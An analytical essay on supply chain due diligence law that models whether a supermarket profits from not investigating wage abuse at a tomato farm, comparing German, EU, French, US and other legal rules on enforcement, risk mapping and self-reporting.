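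Other answers on CSR in Deutschland encourage companies to investigate their supply chains. The yearly analysis should begin with an overview of how the company buys and who its suppliers are, and preventive measures must cover priority risks that the company discovers further down the chain while planning its purchasing. A supermarket that asks its packing houses sensible questions will therefore learn something about farms, and that knowledge will affect what it must do. But because the Act requires only effort, a company that tries to see further and fails for plausible reasons still complies. Authorities will find it hard to distinguish that company from one that sent suppliers letters only to have a record of trying.

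The guidance also lacks the force of a statute. A court could read section 9 more narrowly, and the government can revise its FAQ without parliament's approval. The Act allows the government to issue a binding legal instrument on indirect suppliers, but in November 2025 it had no plans to do so.

More fundamentally, the trigger still relies on journalists, unions and charities to find the abuse, however broadly an indication is defined. The rule on circulation may even discourage companies from joining industry initiatives. A supermarket that joins one receives its list of suspected farms and must act on it, while a competitor that stays out may be able to say it never received the list.

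### Enforcement since 2024

BAFA has to enforce this standard largely alone. Mittwoch and Bremenkamp (2023), in *The German Supply Chain Act*, regard the exclusion of civil liability as the Act's main enforcement weakness.

According to the campaign group FEMNET's summary of BAFA's annual report for 2024, BAFA registered 314 complaints and rejected 228 at the outset because they concerned companies outside the Act or had too little to do with it. That left 86. BAFA closed 48 proceedings after finding no breach, and 42 remained open. These two figures add up to 90, not 86, so one of them may include something other than the remaining complaints. No company had paid a penalty because of a complaint.

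A law can have effects other than fines. FEMNET reports that companies took stronger preventive action once the Act was in force, and that in November 2025 the charity Oxfam obtained compensation from Aldi for workers on a banana plantation in Costa Rica. According to van Rinsum, BAFA had also judged that most companies were applying the rules well. But the deterrent in the supermarket's calculation was a 4.5 percent chance of a fine, and there is no evidence in the complaints record that the chance was that high.

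Since then, the government has asked BAFA to do less. In November 2024, the outgoing government postponed the agency's review of company reports to January 2026, as adelphi's *From ambition to implementation* notes. taz's *Aushöhlung des Lieferkettengesetzes*, an opinion piece, accuses the economics ministry of withdrawing staff from BAFA's supply chain work under the previous minister, Robert Habeck. The cabinet adopted the amendment bill on 3 September 2025, and on 26 September the ministry, now under Habeck's successor, instructed BAFA to pursue only "serious" violations, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). BAFA stopped reviewing reports on 1 October and switched off the online form for submitting them on 7 November.

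The government took these steps in anticipation of an amendment that parliament had not passed. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) expected the Bundestag to adopt it at the beginning of 2026, according to their notice *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*. The Bundestag debated the amendment that January, but no vote followed. In mid-August, according to ZDFheute, the old Act was still in force and BAFA had filled 83 of the 101 posts in its supply chain department. Only 38 of those employees worked on supply chain checks, and two people ran the department's eight units. In an internal letter, the ministry welcomed BAFA's use of supply chain staff for other work. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law at Trier, told ZDFheute that a staff shortage raises a rule-of-law problem if the state can no longer ensure that the law is carried out.

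For the farm, the instruction about serious violations may matter more than the missing reports. The offence that penalises ignorance is failing to analyse a risk after receiving an indication of it. At that stage nobody has established whether the pickers are going unpaid, so BAFA would struggle to call the omission serious. The amendment bill would end fines for skipped risk analyses. A supermarket that left the report on the province unread would then risk a fine only for what it later failed to prevent or repair.

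Germany has until July 2028 to bring its law into line with the EU directive. In July 2026 the governing coalition agreed to do so that autumn, adopting only the EU's minimum rules. In *Implementation of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, a memorandum for the campaign alliance Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, Grabosch (2026) argues that European and international law limit how far Germany may weaken its existing protections. If the coalition proceeds anyway, it will replace the German knowledge trigger with the EU's single approach to direct and indirect partners, but for far fewer companies than the Act covers now.

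## Does a duty to map risks in advance remove the incentive?

The EU approach that Germany has to adopt by July 2028 requires a company to do risk mapping, which means surveying its supply chain for likely harm whether or not anyone has reported a problem. This duty always applies, so a supermarket that skips the survey breaks the law even if its tomato farm has paid every picker in full.

A duty to map risks in advance makes a breach much easier to prove. An authority can ask for the map, and a supermarket without one cannot defend itself by saying it had not heard of any problems.

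### A fine for having no map

Suppose the law fines a company €2 million (F) for having no map that covers the farm. The authority checks companies' files at random, so the supermarket has a 5 percent chance (s) of being checked, whatever is happening at the farm.

Not looking: p·q·(r + L) + s·F = €30,000 + 0.05 × €2,000,000 = €130,000

Looking still costs €120,000, but not looking now costs €130,000. The fine accounts for €100,000 of that, up from €40,000 when it punished only culpable ignorance of abuse that outsiders had exposed. The same formula applied to a German supermarket that ignored a published report, but here the fine does not depend on anyone having published one.

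The mapping duty helps most where abuse is unlikely to be exposed. If abuse at a farm has only a 2 percent chance of exposure, a fine for culpable ignorance would have to exceed €28.5 million to make looking cheaper than not looking, while a fine for having no map would have to exceed only about €2.3 million.

The duty helps less at farms where abuse is likely. If the chance of withheld wages is 50 percent, looking costs a company €270,000 on average, while not looking costs €175,000, including the fine. The expected cost of the remedy rises with the likelihood of abuse but the fine does not, so the authority would have to check almost one company in ten to make looking worthwhile.

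The example also applies the fine to each farm separately, but a company usually has one map or none. A supermarket that buys from 25 such farms and looks at none of them saves €2.25 million. With a 5 percent chance of a check, the fine would have to exceed €45 million to cancel that saving. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which amended the due diligence directive, sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. For the smallest EU companies it covers, with turnover just above €1.5 billion, the maximum is about €45 million. To cancel the saving for a company of that size, an authority would have to impose the maximum fine for a missing document, which seems unlikely.

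### A map drawn to find nothing

The supermarket could also pay a consultant for a map that colours whole countries green, amber or red without identifying any farm. This would cost it less than either searching properly or having no map. The tomato farm's share of the fee would be €5,000. The map would contain nothing about the pickers' wages, so the supermarket would not have to pay for a remedy, and it would have a document to show the authority.

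| Course | Search | Average remedy after a search | Average cost of exposure by outsiders | Average fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | €0 | €0 | €30,000 | €100,000 | €130,000 |
| Shallow map | €5,000 | €0 | €30,000 | €0 | €35,000 |
| Genuine search | €20,000 | €100,000 | €0 | €0 | €120,000 |

The supermarket is much better off with the shallow map. The fine makes it produce a document, but it faces the €500,000 bill only if it learns of the abuse, so it still has a reason not to find out.

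The authority can change this only by judging the quality of maps. If it fined every shallow map it checked as heavily as a missing one, a shallow map would cost €135,000 and the genuine search would again be cheapest. The genuine search would stay cheapest only if the authority recognised and punished more than 85 percent of the shallow maps it checked. If it checked twice as many companies, it could miss more than half of the shallow maps it saw with the same result.

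Recognising a shallow map requires a standard for how much detail a map must contain. French courts have had to develop one.

### How precise must a map be?

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law requires the country's largest companies to publish and carry out a yearly vigilance plan. Mondaq's *Duty of care* lists the plan's five parts: a map of risks, regular assessments of subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, action to prevent or reduce harm, a channel for reports, and a system for monitoring whether the measures work. The map comes first because the other parts depend on it.

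In December 2021 a postal workers' union, SUD PTT, sued the postal group La Poste over that year's plan. La Poste replied that it had produced its risk map collectively and reassessed it every year. The Paris tribunal found that the map described risks so generally that nobody could tell which of La Poste's activities, or which ways of organising them, caused the harm. In December 2023 it ordered La Poste to add a map that would identify, analyse and rank the risks, according to the appeal court's ruling on the case (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2025).

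That ruling, on 17 June 2025, upheld the order, so La Poste still had to produce a proper map. According to a press release from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2025), the order covered four of the plan's five parts, including the map. La Poste (2025) called the ruling a partial confirmation and said that the appeal judges had substantially corrected the tribunal's view of what the duty involves. It also said that it had not contested some of the orders and had already carried them out.

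The appeal court also linked monitoring to the risk map. Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025) explains that a company must monitor the particular risks it has mapped, and that generic indicators are not enough. A supermarket that mapped "labour rights in agriculture" would therefore have trouble designing an indicator, while one that mapped late wages for seasonal pickers in a particular province could track how many were paid on time.

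The case shows that judges can reject a superficial risk map without proof that anyone was harmed. Because French companies publish their plans, a union can find such a flaw by reading the plan, without access to the company's files or to a distant farm. But someone still has to sue, and this case took three and a half years.

Losing also cost La Poste little. The tribunal imposed no financial penalty, as Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French "duty of vigilance"* notes. Parliament included fines of up to €10 million in the 2017 law, but France's Constitutional Council struck them out because the duties were too vague to support a punishment. A judge can order payments if a company defies an order to improve its plan, and victims can sue for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. But the supermarket's calculation would include no fine for a shallow first map.

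French law may also not cover the farm, because it applies to suppliers with which a company has an established commercial relationship. The packing house plainly qualifies, but it is less clear that a farm the supermarket has never dealt with does.

### Directors who must have a way of finding out

American company law replaced a knowledge trigger with a standing duty decades ago. In 1963 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, considered whether the directors of Allis-Chalmers should have discovered that employees were fixing prices. It held that directors did not have to set up a system to search for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect, so a board that had heard nothing was not liable.

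Delaware's Court of Chancery took a different view in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million to resolve claims that it had rewarded doctors for sending it patients, and shareholders sued its directors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to the board. They can be liable for failing to do so even if they never suspected wrongdoing. But he made the standard easy for directors to meet, since only an "utter failure to attempt" to put such a system in place would make them liable, and he approved a settlement under which they paid nothing.

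For more than twenty years, shareholders seldom got far with such claims, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholders alleged that managers had received years of warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure that required managers to report on it. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court held that this was not enough. Food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream, so the board itself needed a way to hear about it. The ruling did not find the directors liable.

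The Blue Bell directors could not defend themselves by saying that nobody had told them about the listeria, because the shareholders' complaint was that they had made no arrangement to be told. The *Caremark* duty thus works like the fine for having no map. It also has the same weakness, because a board that hears a reassuring presentation on food safety twice a year has a system, and a court will rarely find that it made no attempt. French judges asked whether La Poste's map was precise enough, whereas a Delaware judge asks mainly whether the directors tried in good faith.

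Two other features make the duty weaker for the tomato pickers. First, directors owe it to the company and its shareholders, so what matters is whether a risk threatens the business. Contaminated food could ruin a supermarket, but unpaid wages at one farm probably could not. Second, shareholders normally sue after a disaster has cost the company money. The duty also applies in years without a disaster, but hardly anyone enforces it then. In practice, it works more like a fine for abuse that outsiders have exposed than like a random check of the files.

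### Three versions of the EU duty

The EU has changed its position on this question twice since 2024. The table compares the law it adopted that year, the Commission's proposal of February 2025 and the law now in force.

| Version | First survey | In-depth assessment | Asking business partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 directive | Mapping of the whole chain | Wherever harm is likeliest and most severe | First those where harm is likeliest, if reasonable |
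| 2025 proposal | Mapping of the whole chain | Direct partners, and indirect ones on plausible information or suspected evasion | Limited requests to small partners during mapping |
| 2026 directive | Scoping from reasonably available information | Wherever harm is likeliest and most severe | Generally not during scoping, and afterwards only if necessary |

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) divided the search into two steps. A company first had to map its own operations, its subsidiaries and its business partners to find the general areas where harm was most likely and most severe, and then examine those areas in depth. The second step resembles a knowledge trigger, because it depends on what the company found in the first. If the supermarket's map never identifies tomato growing as a risk area, the supermarket avoids a closer look at the farm. To guard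 against this, the directive also required companies to address harm that a proper search should have identified.

It also reduced the reward for ignorance in another way. A company must remedy harm that it caused alone or jointly with others, but not harm that only a business partner caused. If the farm alone is to blame for the withheld wages, the supermarket must try to end the practice, for instance through contractual promises, a corrective plan or changes to its own purchasing, but compensating the pickers is voluntary. Suppose this cuts the cost of a remedy from €500,000 to €50,000. A genuine search then costs €30,000 on average and the shallow map €26,000, so the advantage of not knowing nearly disappears, although the pickers may never receive their back pay.

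The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) kept the mapping step but narrowed the second step, a change the UN human rights office criticized. It defined plausible information as objective information that a company could conclude was reasonably likely to be true. A complaint, a credible media report or repeated problems at a location could qualify. The Commission said expressly that this followed the German Act. The proposal would also have required an in-depth look at an indirect partner if a business relationship made no economic sense and appeared designed to hide a harmful supplier.

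The Commission's case was mainly about cost. Business associations had told it that the 2024 rules were a heavy burden because supply chains are long and complex, and that small suppliers would receive many of the resulting questions. The Commission wanted to spare companies from systematically examining every part of their chains while keeping them responsible for harm they heard about.

The Commission accepted that human rights harm often arises at indirect partners and relied on plausible information to identify that harm, but it had no estimate of how much would go unreported. It cited urgency and prepared a staff document instead of a full impact assessment. The document analysed the effects and estimated some of the savings.

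The size of the savings was disputed. The German think tank cep judged in *Omnibus I Revision of the Supply Chain Directive* that the focus on direct partners would relieve companies only to a limited extent. Agence Europe's *Simplification of CSDDD would have only a limited impact on reducing costs* describes a report, cited by the European Trade Union Confederation, which estimated that the proposed changes as a whole would lose far more in economic welfare than they saved in compliance costs. The confederation has a clear interest in the question, and such estimates rest on assumptions about how much harm the law would have prevented, because no company has to follow it yet.

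Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Omnibus proposal imperils the power of CSDDD for migrant worker rights* found that, of the abuse cases migrant workers reported over six months that involved companies under the directive, 41 percent occurred beyond direct suppliers (tier 1). These cases were already public, so many could have counted as plausible information. The figure supports looking beyond direct suppliers more than it supports abandoning the trigger, whose main weakness is that it misses abuse nobody reports.

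Legislators rejected the focus on direct partners. Shift, a non-profit that works on the UN Guiding Principles, called this significant because the Commission, the member states' governments and the Parliament's lead negotiator had all initially favoured that focus. But the 2026 directive also replaced mapping with a scoping exercise.

### What scoping leaves to the company

Both the original and amended versions ask a company to find general areas of risk across its operations and its chain, so the change looks small on paper. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, describes the original as mapping the value chain and the amended version as scoping general areas. Under the amended version, companies no longer need a comprehensive map of the whole chain, according to Noerr's *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*. They also need not identify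 harm systematically at individual firms, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026).

The most important limit is that companies must base scoping solely on reasonably available information. In recital 39, one of the law's explanatory introductory paragraphs, the European Parliament and Council state that this will generally rule out asking business partners for information. The supermarket can read reports on seasonal work and check where its tomatoes come from, but it does not ask the packing house which farms grew them. The same recital gives companies flexibility in judging what information is reasonably available.

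Under Recital 40, a company does not have to request information from partners in areas where its scoping has identified no likely and severe risk. If the supermarket wrongly classes tomato growing as low-risk, it will not ask the questions that might correct the mistake. It must reassess its measures at least every five years, rather than every year as in the 2024 version. It must reassess sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that new risks have arisen, so knowledge triggers this duty too.

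According to the recital, the directive would not penalise a company that complies fully but still misses some harm. On its own, this protection is fair to companies that search honestly, and companies must still address harm that they should have identified. It becomes a problem when combined with flexibility over sources, because a company that has to consult fewer sources can be blamed for fewer of the harms it misses.

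The scoping rules also let a company that finds harm equally likely or equally severe in several areas start with those involving its direct partners. Read literally, the word "or" would let the supermarket assess the packing house first if wage theft would be equally severe there and at the farm, even if it was much more likely at the farm. An authority could reject that reading as contrary to the directive's risk-based approach, but the supermarket could point to the wording.

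Even after scoping, a company may ask partners only for information it needs, and it may ask smaller partners only if it cannot reasonably get that information elsewhere. Under recital 41, requests should be targeted and proportionate. Recital 42 encourages companies to use digital tools and industry initiatives so that suppliers do not have to answer the same question repeatedly. Recital 43 protects a company that cannot deal with everything at once from penalties for addressing the worst harm first. A separate limit on what large companies may ask of firms with up to 1,000 employees applies only to sustainability reporting, not to due diligence.

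There is a good case for these limits. The European Parliament expects that relying on available information will reduce the number of requests smaller firms receive. A packing house that supplies ten supermarkets might otherwise receive ten questionnaires. If these were as generic as many of those used in Germany, the supermarkets would lose little by not sending them. A cheap first survey also leaves more money for visits to the places that matter. Shift considers the two-step method consistent with UN and OECD standards.

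The worry is that scoping depends on what other people have already written, so regions where nobody investigates may look safe. Pickers without a union would again be the easiest to miss, even though the supermarket had carried out the survey the law required. In the earlier example, the shallow map cost €35,000 because the authority accepted it. If flexibility makes a thin survey lawful, an inspector cannot impose a fine even if she recognises that the survey is inadequate.

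The directive's list of risk factors partly guards against willful blindness. A company must consider the sector, the product and the place, including how well local authorities enforce the law against the relevant kind of harm. A supermarket should therefore treat weak labour inspection as a sign of risk, even if no newspaper has mentioned a particular province. It would be hard to class seasonal harvest work as safe in a region with few inspectors. Whether companies actually treat a lack of reports as a warning depends on how closely authorities examine their reasoning.

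National parliaments have little room to demand more. Recital 38 extends the list of provisions from which national due diligence laws may not diverge, which includes the rules on identifying harm. A country may adopt stricter rules for specific products, services or situations, but not for due diligence across an entire sector. France could perhaps require a more detailed risk map for tomatoes, but not for food retailing as a whole. The directive also allows countries to align their existing laws with it, so French law may stop requiring the precision that judges demanded of La Poste.

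No company has to carry out a scoping exercise under the directive until 26 July 2029. The Commission must publish general guidelines by 26 July 2027, and these could narrow the flexibility considerably. A list of sources to consult, like the one in the American product safety rules, could include labour inspection statistics, court records and the company's own purchase prices. The supermarket can check all of these without asking the packing house anything.

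## Can the law make looking cheaper than ignorance?

Under the rules examined so far, a supermarket that investigates its tomato farm honestly risks a €500,000 bill. Lawmakers can respond in two further ways. They can penalize ignorance by barring companies from selling goods whose origin they cannot prove. They can also encourage companies to investigate by demanding less of those that find a problem themselves than of those that outsiders catch.

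### Goods that customs presumes are tainted

The United States has made ignorance riskier for importers through the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), in force since June 2022. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Forced Labor Enforcement Statistics* explains, the Act presumes that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, are made with forced labour, and bars them from the country. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning it holds until the company proves otherwise. It also covers goods from companies on a government list, and it applies however many contracts separate the importer from Xinjiang. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can stop a jar of sauce bottled in another country if its tomatoes came from Xinjiang, and tomatoes are among the products it watches most closely.

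What the importer must prove depends on how much CBP already knows, according to McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026), in *New Compliance Tools*. If CBP only suspects a connection with Xinjiang, it may detain the goods and give the importer 30 days to respond. The importer can either argue that the Act does not apply because the tomatoes grew elsewhere, or accept that it applies and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that nobody was forced to work. That standard is stricter than the usual civil test of more likely than not. An importer who takes the second route must also have followed the government's due diligence guidance and answered all of CBP's questions. If CBP has already established that the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company, it excludes them, and the importer has 180 days to protest.

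Either argument requires documents from every stage of production. CBP's guidance of June 2026 suggests that sworn statements, redacted or untranslated records and incomplete information about distant suppliers will rarely be enough. In a request for an exception, a gap at one supplier can defeat the whole request. Under the German Act, a supermarket could file the packing house's assurance and face no further inquiry, but an importer who offered CBP the same assurance would probably lose the shipment.

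A similar rule would change the supermarket's calculation. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that customs stops a season's tomatoes from the farm's province, and that a supermarket without records then loses the whole crop, worth €1 million. That raises the average cost of not looking by €100,000, from €30,000 to €130,000. Looking also becomes cheaper, because a border rule does not oblige the supermarket to repay anyone. If it finds withheld wages, it can buy from another farm. If switching costs €100,000 and there is a one-in-five chance of having to switch, looking costs an average of €40,000, including €20,000 for the investigation itself. The supermarket now has a strong financial reason to find out about the farm, but if it switches, the pickers are still owed their wages and their employer has lost a customer.

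### Detentions, releases and departures

CBP stopped about 7,325 shipments under the Act in the fiscal year ending September 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, and released only about 6.5 percent of them, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). It had released a larger share of the first 4,269 shipments it stopped, 37.7 percent, and refused 15.9 percent, with the rest undecided, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing*.

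The counts for the most recent period differ. McAllister and colleagues report 17,651 detentions and 10,959 refusals between October 2024 and April 2026. But *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026) reports that CBP's public total since 2022 was only a little over 18,000 shipments in January 2026. The two figures probably count different things.

None of these figures shows how many importers proved that their goods were made without forced labor. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that CBP does not separate releases based on that proof from releases of goods that the Act never covered. An importer who shows that its tomatoes grew in Spain has traced its supply chain but has proved nothing about how Spanish farms treat their pickers. The presumption therefore mainly rewards importers for knowing where their goods were made.

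There are signs that companies have withdrawn from Xinjiang or sent its products elsewhere. CBP stopped goods worth $483 million between October and December 2023 and $69.16 million in the same months of 2025, a fall of 86 percent. Importers may have stopped buying from the region, but CBP may also have started stopping cheaper goods, and trade between the United States and China had changed for other reasons. *Over-Exposed* (2023), by Alan Crawford and Laura Murphy of Sheffield Hallam University, gives more direct evidence from the solar industry. It found that some large manufacturers had set up separate supply chains without Xinjiang materials for certain customers while still using those materials in other products.

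Tomatoes may follow the same pattern. In December 2024 the BBC reported laboratory tests suggesting that 17 tomato purées, some with "Italian" in their names, contained Chinese tomatoes. Most were supermarkets' own brands in Britain and Germany. The tests show that such tomatoes can still be sold in those countries, but they do not prove that the American ban diverted them there. The supermarkets disputed the results, and Italian processors were importing Chinese tomato paste long before the American law.

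When a buyer leaves, that may be the best available outcome in Xinjiang, where the government organises the labour programmes and independent inspectors cannot work freely. But it is a poor outcome at a farm where the buyer was the largest customer and could have insisted that the pickers be paid.

### A location for every plot

The EU's deforestation regulation goes further, because a company must have the information before it sells anything, whether or not an official asks for it. Companies may sell certain products made from cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood in the EU, or export them, only if the products were legally produced and have no link to recent deforestation (EY, 2026). The company that first places the goods on the EU market must collect the coordinates of the plots of land that produced them. If it cannot get the coordinates, it may not sell the goods. National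 law must allow fines of at least 4 percent of a company's annual turnover in the EU.

A coffee importer therefore can't rely on a map that rates whole countries green or amber. Once it has a farm's coordinates, it can check them cheaply against satellite images of the forest. "Legally produced" also covers labour law, but satellite images can't show whether workers were paid, so the coordinates only tell the importer where to send someone to check. A trader can also attach a clean farm's coordinates to beans from another farm, and importers may drop smallholders who can't supply the data.

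None of this has been tried in practice yet. According to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*, the EU has postponed the regulation twice, and it will now apply to large companies from 30 December 2026 and to individuals and very small firms from 30 June 2027. The latest postponement also required the Commission to review the rules for possible simplification by 30 April 2026. Trellis' *Europe anti-deforestation law delayed* warned that this review could lead to another change before the start date.

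### When monitoring produces the evidence

Making ignorance expensive can fail to encourage a company to look if its own search supplies the evidence against it, as with toxic products. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, described this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), which examined strict liability for employees' offences. Under this rule, the company pays however carefully it supervised its employees.

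Strict liability encouraged the owner of the chemical tank to inspect it, but that owner would have paid for a leak with or without an inspection. Fraud inside a company, by contrast, may never come to light unless the company looks for it. Monitoring for such fraud has two opposing effects, according to *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997). It deters some employees, which reduces the company's fines. It also makes the government more likely to learn of the offences that still happen, perhaps by demanding the company's files, which increases the fines. If the second effect is larger, a company that wants to keep its costs down will not monitor at all.

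In one example, without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each offence. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company can therefore expect to pay an average of one fine without monitoring and one and a half with it, and raising the fine widens that gap.

Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to penalise the offence and the failure to monitor separately. The table applies this solution to their example, with invented amounts. Each offence does €100,000 of harm and monitoring costs €50,000.

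| Rule | Monitoring | Not monitoring | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of €200,000 per detected offence | €350,000 | €200,000 | Not monitoring |
| Fine of €1 million per detected offence | €1,550,000 | €1,000,000 | Not monitoring |
| Fine of €200,000, or €400,000 without monitoring | €350,000 | €400,000 | Monitoring |

The company that monitors still pays €200,000 for each offence the government detects. Since the government detects half of offences, the company's average payment per offence equals the average harm. If monitoring removed all liability, the company would have less reason to prevent offences in other ways, such as changing a bonus scheme that encourages them, and it would expand activities that harm other people.

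Arlen and Kraakman also preferred, in many cases, to reward monitoring and reporting separately. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a company that fears its staff will hide an offence may conclude that it can't earn the reduction and give up monitoring too. The drawback of separate rewards is that courts have to judge whether monitoring was good enough. They thought this manageable, because a court need only ask whether the company failed to take some further measure that was worth its cost.

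They were sceptical of a simpler idea, promising that the authorities will not use a company's own findings against it. A company would hardly believe that prosecutors who knew of an offence would act as if they did not. If the law instead kept audit reports secret from outsiders, as at least 18 American states did in some form by the end of 1996, prosecutors could not use them against guilty employees either.

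### Firms that reported themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tested discounts for monitoring and reporting on a large scale. Under its Audit Policy, in its present form since 2000, EPA can reduce the fine for a company that finds and reports its own violation of environmental law. If the company meets nine conditions, EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. If it meets all but the first, EPA cuts that part by 75 percent.

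1. It found the violation through an audit or a compliance system.
2. It was not looking because the law required it to.
3. It told EPA within 21 days.
4. It acted before the government or a private plaintiff would have found the violation anyway.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days.
6. It took steps to prevent another.
7. It had not recently committed the same violation.
8. The violation did no serious actual harm and broke no existing order.
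9. It cooperated with EPA.

The agency may still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. It also promises not to ask for audit reports routinely, and not to recommend criminal prosecution of a company that discloses in good faith and meets the conditions for that protection. The 21 days begin when anyone working for the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred.

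The second condition would matter in supply chain law. If a statute already requires a company to map its risks, the problems it finds by doing so are not voluntary discoveries, so the company would get no credit for them under a policy copied from EPA's.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that reported themselves and promised to keep policing their operations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators shifted their attention from these firms to others, and on average the reduced scrutiny seemed justified. But Toffel and Short's 2008 working paper found that facilities with clean records had fewer accidents that released toxic pollution after committing to police themselves, while there was no evidence of such a decline at facilities with worse records.

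Firms choose whether to report, so those that do may already have been about to improve. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if inspectors had recently visited or taken action against them. Short later concluded from a study of industrial sites under the Clean Air Act that monitoring firms does more than warning them to make them keep their promises, according to *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. A discount for honesty therefore works alongside inspections but cannot replace them. If BAFA no longer checks, a German supermarket would have little reason to report itself in exchange for a discount.

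### The online service that deleted posts

Internet law provides the clearest example of a company that increased its legal risk by checking what its users posted. In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a message board, and Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for libel. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, screened posts for offensive words and had volunteers remove messages that broke its rules. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for the post much as a newspaper is for a letter it prints. Four years earlier, another court had treated CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its service, more like a bookshop, liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. Together, the rulings gave other services a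 reason not to moderate their message boards.

Congress reversed the result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under it, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users write, and a service is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. The following year, a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that a service keeps this protection even after someone has told it about a libel. Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal crimes and copyright, but for libel it removed both the penalty for looking and the duty to act on what a service finds. A similar rule for the supermarket would let it read the report on the farm and do nothing about it.

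The EU's Digital Services Act keeps the duty to act on knowledge. Under Article 6, a company that hosts users' material is protected from liability as long as it does not know the material is illegal, and removes it promptly once it does. On its own, this knowledge trigger might discourage companies from searching. Article 7 adds that a company does not lose its protection solely because it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and with diligence. But if the investigation finds an illegal post, the company knows about it and must remove it to stay protected.

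So Article 7 protects a company for looking, but not for failing to act afterwards. That can be enough to make looking worthwhile for a website, because deleting a post costs very little. An equivalent rule would help the supermarket much less, because it is deterred mostly by the €500,000 remedy.

### Letting those who look pay in stages

A lawmaker could reduce that bill for companies that find abuse themselves. Suppose the supermarket may then fix the problem in stages, which costs it €200,000. It settles the most urgent debts itself and ensures that the farm pays full wages from now on, while the farm repays the remaining debts over several seasons. A supermarket that waits for outsiders to expose the abuse still owes €500,000, plus the €2 million fine for ignorance it should have avoided.

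Looking: c + p × €200,000 = €20,000 + 0.2 × €200,000 = €60,000

Not looking: p·q·(r + L + F) = 0.2 × 0.1 × €3,500,000 = €70,000

Looking is now the cheaper course, which neither measure could achieve alone.

| Rule | Looking | Not looking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | €120,000 | €30,000 |
| Fine for culpable ignorance only | €120,000 | €70,000 |
| Staged remedy only | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| Both | €60,000 | €70,000 |

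The combination also changes which farms the supermarket would rather not visit. Originally, the more it suspected abuse at a farm, the more it saved by not looking. With both measures, suspicion gives it a reason to look. If the chance of abuse is 50 percent, looking costs €120,000 and not looking costs €175,000.

However, looking is cheaper only if the authority proves its case in more than three out of four exposed cases. At the 60 percent success rate assumed earlier for a "should have known" standard, not looking costs €54,000 and is cheaper again. At a farm where abuse has only a 2 percent chance of exposure, not looking costs €14,000 even if the authority always succeeds.

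For such farms, the staged remedy works better with a duty to map risks. If the chance of a check is still 5 percent, an honest search is the cheapest option once the authority recognises just over 25 percent of the superficial maps it checks. Without the staged remedy, it would have to recognise more than 85 percent. At the farm where exposure is least likely, recognising about half is enough with the staged remedy, but without it even recognising every superficial map checked would not be.

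### What the pickers give up

The staged remedy is a partial safe harbour, meaning that it shields a company from some of its liability if the company meets stated conditions. Its drawback is that the pickers may receive €300,000 less if the farm never repays its share. EPA's discount has less of this drawback because it reduces a fine owed to the state. It would be better for a law to discount fines wherever it can, but a supermarket that looks and then acts owes no fine, so the law can discount only the remedy. The state could pay the difference from a public fund, but this would risk subsidising farms that cheat.

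Even without one, the exchange may favour the pickers. If the supermarket doesn't look, outsiders expose abuse at one farm in fifty, so the €500,000 remedy averages €10,000 per farm. If it looks, it finds abuse at one farm in five and pays €200,000 each time, which averages €40,000 per farm. Pickers whose abuse would have been exposed anyway receive less, but many more pickers gain. The calculation assumes that the supermarket does what it promised, and someone will have to check that it does.

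Rewarding paperwork is a more serious danger. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee, 2022) criticises American law for giving companies extraordinarily generous sentencing credit for compliance plans that failed. EPA has moved some way in that direction. According to the National Law Review, its online system automatically closes certain disclosures about chemical reporting without a penalty, subject to spot checks. Companies have used the Audit Policy more for missed reports than for pollution, so its record is less informative about expensive problems like the supermarket's.

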